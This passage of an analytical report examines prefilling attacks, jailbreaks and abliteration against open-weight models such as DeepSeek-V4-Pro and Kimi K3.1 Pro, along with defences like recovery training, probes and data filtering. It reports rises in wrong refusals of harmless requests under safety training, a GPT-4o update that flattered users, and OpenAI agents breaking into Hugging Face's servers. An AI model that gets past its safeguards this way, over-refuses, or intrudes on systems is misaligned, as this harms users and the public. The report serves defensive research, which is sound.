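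The effect of recovery training on harmless requests is less clear. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues say that it often caused models to refuse them at double-digit rates, and they report a particular problem with Llama 2. On XSTest, which tests for unnecessary refusals, they list 12.8% for the retrained Gemma 2 and 14.0% for the original. From their description, the 12.8% may be an increase over the original rate and not a total. If it is a total, the training did not increase wrong refusals on this test. If it is an increase, the training nearly doubled them.

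ShallowDefend has the clearest drawback, an increase in wrong refusals. With the reward for the right decision, wrong refusals on XSTest rose from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama 3.1 and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen3. On XSB, a harder set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, they rose from 30.0% to 54.4% for Llama 3.1 and from 15.6% to 56.8% for Qwen3. General knowledge and reasoning scores hardly changed. Training a model to decide on safety before every reply evidently makes it more likely to refuse requests that only sound harmful.

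Host-run defences can be more precise. The probe wrongly stopped 0.4% of the XSTest requests on Gemma 2 and at most 1.8% on seven ordinary benchmarks, and each check took about 25 milliseconds. Backtracking slows responses but does not reduce accuracy. On harmful requests, where the models reset often, users waited about a second longer for the first useful word and the system produced about 12% less usable text. On ordinary tasks the models almost never reset.

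Recovery training may also have a deeper conflict with ordinary training. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues point out that training a model to follow instructions rewards smooth continuations, while recovery training rewards abrupt breaks. The model's behavior depends on which kind of training dominates, so a developer who adds more instruction training may weaken the model's ability to recover.

### Further training by the downloader

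That conflict shows up quickly when someone fine-tunes a protected model. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues fine-tuned a recovery-trained Gemma 2 9B on the harmless Alpaca instructions, without trying to remove the protection. Within 50 steps, the share of requests it refused after a 100-token prefill fell from 90% to 10%.

Qi and colleagues had been more optimistic. They found that their retrained Llama 2 lost less of its safety than the original when they fine-tuned it on harmless data. Fine-tuning on harmful data still broke the retrained model's safety, though in several cases less thoroughly than the original's. The two studies may differ because they used different models and because only the later one clearly measured refusal after a long prefill. That measurement makes the later result more relevant to prefilling.

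The probe was much more robust to fine-tuning, which seems to preserve the signal it detects. It still stopped more than 99% of requests after 1,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning. After harmful fine-tuning, it stopped about 90% of requests on Gemma 2 and nearly all on Llama 2.

Qi and colleagues also designed a fine-tuning method that keeps the model's predictions for the first five tokens of each answer close to those of the original model. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 88.9% of requests with the usual method and 4.6% with the constrained one. On harmless data, the constrained models learned their new tasks about as well in most cases. Only the person who does the fine-tuning can apply the method, so it suits a company that offers fine-tuning as a service. It also protects only the opening of an answer, which a prefill replaces.

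### Signs of use in released models

A partial search found no model card or release note reporting the use of recovery training, circuit breakers or backtracking in a released Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma or DeepSeek model. The closest case is Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 8B that Zou and colleagues built at the company Gray Swan AI by combining circuit breakers with other ways of controlling internal states. Prefilling never succeeded against Cygnet in their tests, and it scored slightly better than Meta's original on general ability. Meta's own release of Llama 3 does not include these protections.

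The developers have had access to these ideas. Some of the researchers who developed recovery training worked at Google DeepMind, and most of those who developed backtracking worked at Meta, which released Llama 4 the following year. If Meta had used effective recovery training in Llama 4, short prefills should rarely work on it, but in the fifty-model comparison they worked about as well as on Llama 3.3. Either Meta did not use such training or later stages of its pipeline undid it.

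OpenAI's GPT-OSS models may have had similar training, since they usually recover when a prefill starts their reasoning. They almost never recover when an attacker skips the reasoning stage, so any such training did not extend to the answer.

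## Tests of models released in 2026

FAR.AI, which also ran the fifty-model comparison, tested prefills on two large open-weight models released in 2026, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Both refused nearly every plain harmful request but answered nearly every one after a prefill, which suggests that their developers had not trained them to recover from a harmful start.

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro

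*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 11 May 2026) reports tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's official interface. The model refused all direct harmful requests, which concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and terrorism. The researchers then tried three attacks, two of which worked without a prefill.

| Attack | What the attacker writes | Attacker's time | Success rate |
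|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak made for DeepSeek-V3.2 | User's message | About 15 minutes | 100% |
| New jailbreak | User's message and system message | About 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Prefill | User's message, system message and start of the answer | About 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The system message gives the model standing instructions before the conversation begins. Prefilling took the most time and access but worked no better than the other two attacks. Neither better recovery alone nor a host that refused prefills would have protected this model, because a user who could only type a message could get the same help.

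DeepSeek controlled the servers in this test, so any filter it ran failed to stop the attacks. They should work at least as well on a downloaded copy.

Struppek and colleagues do not report how many requests they used, how often they repeated each one, or who judged the answers. Success rates ranged from 98% to 100% across domains. A single failure in a test of five domains with 50 requests each, for example, would give 98% in one domain and 99.6% overall. A test of about that size is large enough to rule out chance as the cause of the jump from zero.

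The researchers also found that the jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, which counters the common doubt that jailbreaks produce compliant but muddled text. However, they did not publish the scores or give a separate figure for the prefill.

Brůna and colleagues found a much lower success rate for DeepSeek V4 Flash, another model in the V4 series, through the same company's interface. Neither model gave a harmful answer to a direct request. After a prefill, V4 Flash gave fully harmful answers to 19 of 100 requests, and V4-Pro to 99.6%. The models, requests and judges all differed, but the prefills probably account for much of the gap. Brůna and colleagues used one generic opening, whereas FAR.AI's prefill took two and a half hours of work and came with a system message. A low success rate for a generic prefill is therefore weak evidence that a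 model recovers well.

### What carried over from the previous DeepSeek generation

The attack that succeeded every time had been shared on social media when DeepSeek-V3.2 was current, and it worked on V4-Pro without any change. Struppek and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek's updates to the model's safeguards, if there were any, did not address this known weakness. The conclusion is sound for this one attack. A developer can train a new model to refuse the jailbreaks that circulated for the previous one, and the 100% success rate means that DeepSeek either did not do this or did it without effect.

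Attackers could also use the old text on the new model from the day of its release, for any number of requests. DeepSeek can change its hosted version at any time, but it cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded.

This evidence covers one jailbreak, which changes the user's message and lets the model write the start of its answer, so it does not measure recovery from a prefill. FAR.AI gives no success rate for its prefill on V3.2, so the test cannot show whether V4-Pro recovers better or worse than its predecessor.

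In the fifty-model comparison, the full-size May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful answers to 53.6% of requests within five plain tries and 96.1% within five prefilled ones. V4-Pro, tested on a different set of requests, refused every plain request and answered 99.6% after a prefill. If the two sets are about equally hard, DeepSeek greatly improved ordinary refusal within a year but did not improve recovery after a prefill at all. The smaller R1 models and several Qwen releases changed in the same way.

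### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's Kimi is outside the five main families, but it helps show whether the DeepSeek result is unusual. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (9 November 2026), Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine tested the model with requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. It complied with 0.3% of direct requests. When the researchers began each answer with the same short text, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests.

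The 0.3% rate implies at least 286 direct answers, since one compliant answer among fewer would round to 0.4% or more. The rate is per answer, so someone who repeats a request is more likely to get a harmful answer. If every request had the same independent 0.3% chance on each try, 115 plain tries would produce at least one harmful answer for about 29% of requests. Even with this generous allowance for persistence, plain requests would succeed about 70 percentage points less often than the prefill.

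The 99.4% is a maximum ("up to"), so it does not mean that K3.1 Pro and V4-Pro are equally vulnerable. The exact rate matters less than the use of one fixed text, because an attacker does not need to write an opening for each request or recognise the best of many answers. This matches the weakest kind of attacker considered in the fifty-model comparison, one who uses a single variant of a single strategy.

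Kimi-K2-Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model in that comparison, gave at least one harmful answer to every request over 115 prefilled tries per request. K3.1 Pro nearly matches that rate with a single prefilled text. This does not establish that the newer model is worse at recovering from a prefill, because a tester who studies one model can look for a text that works well on it, while the older model was tested with the same list of strategies as all fifty models in the comparison.

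Anyone can now download K3.1 Pro from Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, which lists 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot promised the weights by 4 November and says it removed cyber-related data from the model's training, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up about 2.8 terabytes, or the memory of about 35 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes each. Few individuals own that much hardware, so most users will rent it or use a commercial host, which can refuse prefills.

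### Kimi K3 and tasks that a model does not refuse

An earlier test of Kimi K3 shows why a prefilling success rate means little without a refusal rate to compare it with. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated the model's hacking ability and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's launch and four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. They found that the model's safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting" exploit development or offensive cyber operations.

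The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* put this more strongly, reporting that the model helped "without pushback". The institutes' wording, in the version updated on 12 August, is narrower. They give no refusal rate, and a model could occasionally refuse without preventing the tests. They call the assessment preliminary, and they mainly measured the model's capabilities.

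In one set of tasks, the model had to turn 41 known flaws in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into working exploits. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of the 24% scored by GLM-5.2, which the institutes describe as the most cyber-capable open-weight model as of June. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target, which the strongest models achieved on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts.

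Kimi K3 does not refuse this kind of work, so a prefill gives an attacker no advantage. If vulnerability to prefilling is measured by the points that a prefill adds, a developer could lower it by training the model to refuse less.

The two Kimi results are compatible because the tests differed. FAR.AI asked for help with attacks, whereas the institutes set technical exercises like those security professionals carry out. A model may refuse an openly malicious question about hacking and still work through an exploit when the task looks like ordinary security testing. The results therefore do not show that Moonshot made K3.1 Pro more cautious than K3. On such dual-use tasks, the limits of a model's ability probably restrict misuse more than its refusals do.

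Kimi K3 does seem to refuse some requests. Mindgard, an AI security testing company, told the BBC that in July it had found a way to jailbreak Kimi K2.6 and a variant called K3 Swarm, according to Știrile ProTV's Romanian-language article *Cercetătorii au convins un IA chinez*. A jailbreak would be unnecessary if the models had answered anyway. Mindgard withheld the essential details of its method and did not establish whether the dangerous answers would work in practice.

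### The other families

The only evidence on the 2026 releases of Qwen and Gemma comes from tests of small versions by Yang et al. and Zhou et al. The largest versions may behave differently, particularly Qwen models with a reasoning stage, because size affected the rates of such models under prefilling in the fifty-model comparison.

Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba launched its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Users therefore cannot run their own copy, and Alibaba can decide whether to let them write the start of an answer. Its hosted service has allowed this for earlier Qwen models, so keeping the weights private would not by itself stop a prefilling attack.

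### Developers' figures and public safety indexes

In a message to Mindgard that the company shared with the BBC, Moonshot said that its model had generally shown a high refusal rate for such requests in internal evaluations. The statement gives no number and does not mention attacks. A high refusal rate on direct requests does not establish that a model resists prefilling. In FAR.AI's tests, K3.1 Pro refused 99.7% of direct requests but failed almost completely after a prefill. To show how well a model recovers, a developer would have to publish refusal rates for the same requests with and without a prefill.

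Public indexes now compare many models, but a partial search found none that reports a separate rate for prefilling. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests the chemical and biological safeguards of 54 models with single-message and multi-turn jailbreaks. Its November 2026 reports put the chance that a single attempt succeeds against GPT-6.2 Astra, a hosted OpenAI model, at 1.4% for chemical misuse and 2.9% for biological misuse.

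Those rates are not directly comparable with FAR.AI's. They give the chance of success per attempt across a stock of attacks, many of which fail, while FAR.AI reports the success rate of one well-chosen attack. A model could have a low rate per attempt even if one particular text gets past its safeguards almost every time. Gray Swan also takes the attacks for its tests from its public contests and counts each user message as an attempt, which suggests that contestants attack through their messages and cannot prefill the model's answer.

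Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December that combines five evaluations, one of which tests whether refusals hold under "common adversarial techniques". Artificial Analysis runs open-weight models locally without added safety classifiers, which matches what a downloader gets. The score also rewards models for answering harmless requests, so a model cannot do well by refusing everything.

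A combined score can hide a weakness to prefilling even when prefilling is one of the attacks tested. Suppose an index gives equal weight to five tests, one of which consists of four equally weighted attacks. A model that fails completely against one of those attacks loses only five points out of 100. Someone who downloads the model to misuse it would choose that attack, so the useful figure is the worst result for any single attack.

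FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four models, none of them open-weight. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. The estimates for the four models varied more than a hundredfold. By comparison, the 150 minutes that FAR.AI gives for its DeepSeek prefill would cost $250 at an assumed wage of $100 an hour, though the two estimates may count costs differently.

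### Requests, judges and the choice of models

The requests in these tests are mostly private, for good reasons. A published list could be dangerous, and Gray Swan keeps its test items secret so that developers do not train on them. But this means outsiders cannot tell how blatant the requests were. If a tester uses only openly malicious requests, a model will refuse nearly all of them without a prefill, so the prefill will seem to add more than it would with subtler ones.

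Small differences between models also can't be interpreted, because the requests are private and the judges are unnamed. The judges in the fifty-model comparison sometimes disagreed by more than 50 points about the same answers, so a difference of 0.2 points between DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro is meaningless. Judge error is much less likely to explain the rise from almost zero to almost 100% in both models, unless the judge badly misread prefilled answers in particular.

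Access can also vary within one test. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tests the hosted version of Kimi K3 with its reasoning stage and the provider's filter on, and the official weights on another host with both off. Any difference between the two could come from the filter or from the reasoning stage. Reasoning alone changed the refusal rate of some models in the fifty-model comparison by more than 60 points.

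Testers also choose which models to examine and which results to publish. FAR.AI says it tells developers about weaknesses they can patch and shares unpatched or unpatchable ones more widely. Weaknesses in downloaded models cannot be patched, so this policy makes a public report more likely for an open-weight model that fails than for one that resists. Two failures in two published tests therefore cannot show what proportion of 2026 releases would fail. Estimating that proportion would require choosing the models in advance and publishing every result.

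## What this means for safeguards on downloadable models

Prefilling still works on open-weight models released in 2026. Whoever runs a downloaded model controls decoding and can switch off any filter around it, and the developer cannot repair copies that people already have. A common conclusion is that only two protections can survive a download: safeguards built into the parameters, and keeping the model from learning dangerous knowledge in the first place. This reasoning is mostly sound when people run the model on their own hardware, but weaker when they use it through a host. People can also remove safeguards built into the parameters.

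### From control of decoding to the parameters

Prefilling is one of several things a person can do when they control decoding. Varying the randomness settings also weakened refusal in Llama 2 7B, and a user can make particular tokens less likely, such as the reset token used in backtracking.

A user can also prefill again after a refusal, which Struppek and colleagues name as a subject for further study. If a model recovered from each prefill 95% of the time, independently, it would recover from ten in a row only about 60% of the time. The closest test so far, in RECAP, repeated a harmful start up to three times with little loss of safety, but only in the reasoning stage.

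Users of downloadable models often don't control decoding. Most people will use a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro through a commercial host, and they can prefill its responses only if the host allows it.

Filters also work only if the operator keeps them on. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) consider filters worth releasing with a model, though anyone who has the model can trivially disable them. A company that runs a chatbot for its customers has good reason to leave the filter on.

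The claim that nobody can patch a released copy is the firmest part of the argument. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. As Casper and colleagues point out, OpenAI could not do the same with GPT-OSS-120B, which people download from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, adds that the developer of a hosted model can see who is using it and for what.

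Old copies become somewhat less important as better models appear. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), quoted in Import AI (2026), found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A flawed copy from last year is therefore less attractive to an attacker who can get this year's model. But the old copy can still do everything it could at release, and this year's model may have the same flaw. Struppek and colleagues jailbroke DeepSeek-V4-Pro with an attack they took unchanged from its predecessor.

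Anyone who has a model's parameters can also change them. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make harmful changes laborious enough. Safeguards in the parameters therefore differ from filters in how much work they take to remove, and they can take very little.

### What fixing prefilling would gain

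Even if a developer blocked every prefilling attack, a downloader could still use an abliterated copy of the model, which somebody has edited to suppress refusal. Abliterated models therefore give an idea of how much a developer would gain by blocking prefills. Struppek and colleagues sent each ClearHarm request five times, without a prefill, to abliterated versions of three models. The table compares the strict ASR of these versions with the results for the original models with prefills, in percent. For GPT-OSS-120B, the prefills skip the reasoning stage.

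| Model | Abliterated, five tries | Best prefilling strategy, five tries | All prefilling strategies, 115 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 78.2 | 32.4 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 91.6 | over 90 | 97.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 98.3 | 92.2 | at least 99 |

Struppek and colleagues say the abliterated models roughly match an attacker who can use every prefilling strategy. In that comparison, prefilling gets 115 tries per request and abliteration only five. With five tries each, abliteration succeeded on 82 more of the 179 requests than prefilling did for Qwen3-Next Thinking and 11 more for GPT-OSS-120B, while the two success rates were close for Qwen3-Next Instruct. A prefill written for Qwen3-Next Thinking, combined with ending the reasoning stage early, reached a success rate of 83.8%.

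The study also compared the quality of answers from prefilled and abliterated models. For each request, the researchers took the answer from each that the judges had rated most helpful, giving priority to longer ones, and asked GPT-5.2 which was clearer, more complete and deeper. They ran each comparison in both orders to cancel any preference for the answer shown first. GPT-5.2 preferred the abliterated model's answer in 92.2% of cases for Qwen3-Next Thinking and 85.8% for Instruct, but it preferred the prefilled answer in 86.9% of cases for GPT-OSS-120B.

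The method probably favoured prefilling, because it compared the best of up to 115 prefilled answers with the best of five others. That makes the Qwen result more convincing and the GPT-OSS result less so. Answer length may also matter, since a judge that scores completeness and depth will tend to rate long answers higher. Abliteration can also reduce a model's general ability, which might explain the GPT-OSS result. Struppek and colleagues call the comparison preliminary.

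Blocking every prefill would do little to reduce the help available to someone willing to use an abliterated copy of the model. That person would probably get better answers than before from Qwen3-Next, but might get less detailed ones from GPT-OSS-120B, which would be a modest gain for the developer.

Abliterated copies are also easy to find. Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. A free tool can make one in as little as a few minutes. Peter Garraghan, the founder of Mindgard, told CBS News that "every open-weight model has an abliterated version of it". That is probably an exaggeration for models that were released last week or need 35 graphics processors, but it seems close to the truth for popular small ones. Because recovery ends in a refusal, an edit that suppresses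 refusal should also weaken recovery, though this needs testing.

Better recovery from prefills would help more against people who can write the start of an answer but cannot change the model's parameters, such as customers of a host that accepts prefills. It would also help with very large new models until someone publishes an edited copy. In both cases, it would remove an attack that needs no special hardware.

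### Whether extra effort stops anyone

A safeguard that people can get around may still stop those who won't make the effort. This is a reasonable defence of refusal training. Whether it also justifies work on prefilling depends on the other routes to the same answer, because an attacker will take the easiest one. If $c$ stands for the effort that each route takes, the attacker's effort is

$$C = \min(c_{\text{prefill}},\; c_{\text{jailbreak}},\; c_{\text{abliterate}},\; c_{\text{fine-tune}}).$$

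Making prefilling harder raises $C$ only if prefilling is currently the easiest route. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the public jailbreak took about a tenth as long as the prefill, so an attacker would still have needed only about 15 minutes if DeepSeek had made prefilling impossible. Prefilling may be the easiest route on Kimi K3.1 Pro, because a single short text worked on nearly every request in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* and few people have the hardware to edit the model.

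Technical skill matters less than it might seem, because people share ways to get around safeguards. WXXI News describes a cybercrime forum where one user asked how to bypass a model's safeguards and another recommended the free abliteration tool. In a pro-ISIS chat room, somebody claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to work out how much explosive an attack on a skyscraper would need. These are anecdotes, and better evidence is hard to get because nobody can monitor models that people run at home.

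Some people will give up after a refusal. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at NCITE, a US research consortium on counterterrorism, worries about a cheerful, unrestricted model encouraging isolated people in violent plans. A plain refusal could make a difference to them, and the newer Qwen and DeepSeek releases refuse much more often than the older ones. Better recovery from prefills would not help here, because someone who gives up after a refusal won't try a prefill. It deters only people who know about prefills but don't know about abliterated models or can't run them, and that is likely to be a small group among people with their own hardware.

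### Leaving out the knowledge

Prefilling, jailbreaks and abliteration all extract information that a model has already learned. If the developer removes dangerous texts from the training data, there is less to extract, and the attacker has to supply the information some other way. In the earlier notation, the chance of a harmful answer is $P(h_1 \mid x)$ multiplied by $P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$. Refusal training mostly lowers the first factor, which a prefill bypasses by supplying $h_1$. Filtering the data lowers the second, which still depends on the model after a prefill. A model that has not learned the facts is unlikely to continue correctly, however its answer begins.

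O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering knowledge related to biological weapons out of training data. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. Their filter first looked for words from a list that Llama 3.3 70B had compiled from specialist papers. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these words to need any further check. In one version, the researchers discarded all the rest, which came to 8.42% of the main training documents. In the other, they ran a small classifier on some of the rest and kept the documents it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

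The filtered models had much less knowledge of the sensitive topics and did about as well as before on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of relevant papers, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this substantially, lasting more than ten times as long as models protected by circuit breakers or similar methods. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid the circuit breakers but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

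10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps can run several thousand. They expect getting good data to be the main obstacle. The fairly harmless dataset in their experiment and its accompanying tests cost over $200,000 to make, and a dangerous one might be harder to put together. They do not know how much effort an attacker would need to make a dataset that works. Even so, making a dataset and training on it is much harder than downloading an edited model.

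Filtering fails when the attacker can supply the missing information. The filtered models answered questions about a relevant paper well when given its abstract. Adding circuit breakers prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little in such cases, because a person who can look up the information does not need the model to find it. This argument is weaker if the model can explain or combine what the person found.

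Filtering also does not make a model less compliant. O'Brien and colleagues found that models another team had trained without toxic or harmful text were not consistently harder to fine-tune for harm than ordinary models. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or compliance. A filtered model may therefore still fail a prefilling test if the judge counts fluent but poorly informed answers as successful attacks.

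Later work mostly supports filtering training data, though on small models. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went beyond filtering and suppressed medical knowledge during training, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In a model with one billion parameters, restoring that knowledge took more than 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens as after filtering alone. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that removing viral proteins from the training data made models of up to three billion parameters worse at tasks on viral proteins, and that the effect grew with model size. Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 2.8 trillion parameters, is about 400 times as large as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, so applying these trends to it requires a large extrapolation.

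However, Casper and colleagues cite a test in which one implementation of data filtering was ineffective on GPT-OSS. They infer that the details of the implementation matter, and complain that developers rarely say how much data they removed. O'Brien and colleagues similarly criticize companies, including Meta and OpenAI, for mentioning filtering without saying how they did it or how they checked the results.

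Moonshot has published results for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a very large model, after removing cyber-related data from its training text and reinforcement-learning exercises. According to The Indian Express, the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal hacking benchmark, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Nobody outside the company has verified the results. If the score is a share of tasks, filtering doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19.0%, but the model could still do about four tasks in five. The filtered model also outperformed its predecessor.

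This effect is much weaker than the one O'Brien and colleagues found for biology, possibly because of the subject. Casper and colleagues list hacking as an open problem for filtering because attack and defence draw on the same knowledge, and Moonshot wanted to keep the model's general coding skills. The published figures do not show how quickly fine-tuning would close the gap.

### What hosts can do

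A company that hosts an open-weight model for customers can use most of the same safeguards as a company with a closed model. It can screen requests and answers, check who its customers are, close accounts, and refuse prefills, as Anthropic does for its newer Claude models. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud instead offer prefilling as a feature of their hosted services.

In an audit, Agarwal found that results for Kimi K3 differed materially between the developer's own service, which had its filter on, and another company's service, which had no filter. Agarwal concluded that a single summary figure for a model is not stable enough to guide policy.

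Sites that distribute models for download, such as Hugging Face, can limit access to models that people have trained specifically for harmful purposes, according to a WXXI News account of the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned. Removing abliterated models would make them harder to find but would not affect existing copies. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the free abliteration tool, is already preparing to keep the tool available if the sites take such models down.

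How well a closed model is protected depends on how much effort its host puts into safeguards. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* lists safeguards including refusal training, filters on requests and answers, and monitors that read a model's reasoning before it answers. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four hosted models to estimate the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood these attacks, but jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. Jailbreaking xAI's Grok 4.5 cost $58 for every domain and $24 for the hacking domain alone.

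These figures assume a low-effort attacker, and FAR.AI says that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks for some models about tenfold. At $58, a hosted model is hardly better protected than a downloadable one, but its host can improve the defences after release. FAR.AI reports that every weakness it found already has a known defence, and Google and xAI can add those defences for all their users at once. A host can also act on misuse it detects. According to CBS News, Anthropic banned and reported the accounts of people it discovered using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons.

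### The dispute over open release

The arrival of Kimi K3 in July 2026 set off a public argument about whether the United States should restrict open-weight models. On 24 July, a group of companies published a letter opposing restrictions. Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 signatories in Fortune that day, and Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which includes the letter's text, lists more than 270 by 3 August. The longer list includes Google, Meta and Mistral, whose models are among those researchers have tested with prefills.

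The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of a released model and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They conclude that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that many outside researchers will find weaknesses, develop safeguards and improve the models over time. They add that closed models can also fail, and in ways outsiders cannot see.

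The history of prefilling supports part of this. Struppek and colleagues could test fifty models under the same conditions only because the weights were public, and the experiments on recovery training needed access to the parameters. But developers have not repaired the weakness since it was found. Vega and colleagues described the attack in 2023, Qi and colleagues published a partial remedy in 2024, and prefills still worked on new releases in 2026.

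When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate, because the safeguards on closed models such as Claude Opus misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack (CBS News). The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that the attacking models were not open-weight.

Anthropic did not sign the letter, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) calls the company its most prominent holdout. In an Anthropic post, Amodei writes that guardrails are very difficult to apply to open weights and that nobody can withdraw the weights after release, but he does not conclude that governments should ban them. He argues that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because the people who would misuse them are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He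 considers models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

Amodei doubts that open release generally favours defenders. In biology, he expects an attacker with a capable model to work much faster than anyone can develop and distribute a vaccine. He therefore wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and many of the letter's signatories sell chips, cloud services or products built on open ones. Neither side claims that refusal training will keep working after release.

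If refusals do not hold, tests before release have to measure what a model can do without them. Kimi K3.1 Pro would have done very well if judged only by its refusals. Casper and colleagues recommend testing open-weight models after the kinds of tampering users can carry out. The British and American institutes did something similar when they compared Kimi K3 with closed American models and switched off the safeguards around the closed models (TechInformed).

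Official bodies have drawn cautious conclusions so far. AISI, as quoted by The Decoder, warns that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The International AI Safety Report recommends that developers assess a model's potential for harm before releasing it, and acknowledges that the same abilities often serve medicine and research. In April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives attended a demonstration of abliterated models, and one of them, Andy Ogles, called it frightening how readily available such software was. China's draft export controls go furthest. They would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools for finding software vulnerabilities, based on what a system can do regardless of which requests it refuses.

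Weidmann rejects the premise that developers should build refusals into models, so he welcomes weak safeguards in downloadable ones. He told NPR, in a report carried by WXXI News, that an AI model is a tool for finding and processing information, much like a search engine, and that a very small set of companies now decides what is acceptable. He argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power for good. His argument is strongest for refusals on legal but controversial subjects, where it is fair to ask who gave the companies the right to decide. It is much weaker for the requests in ClearHarm, because answering them helps only someone who wants to cause harm.
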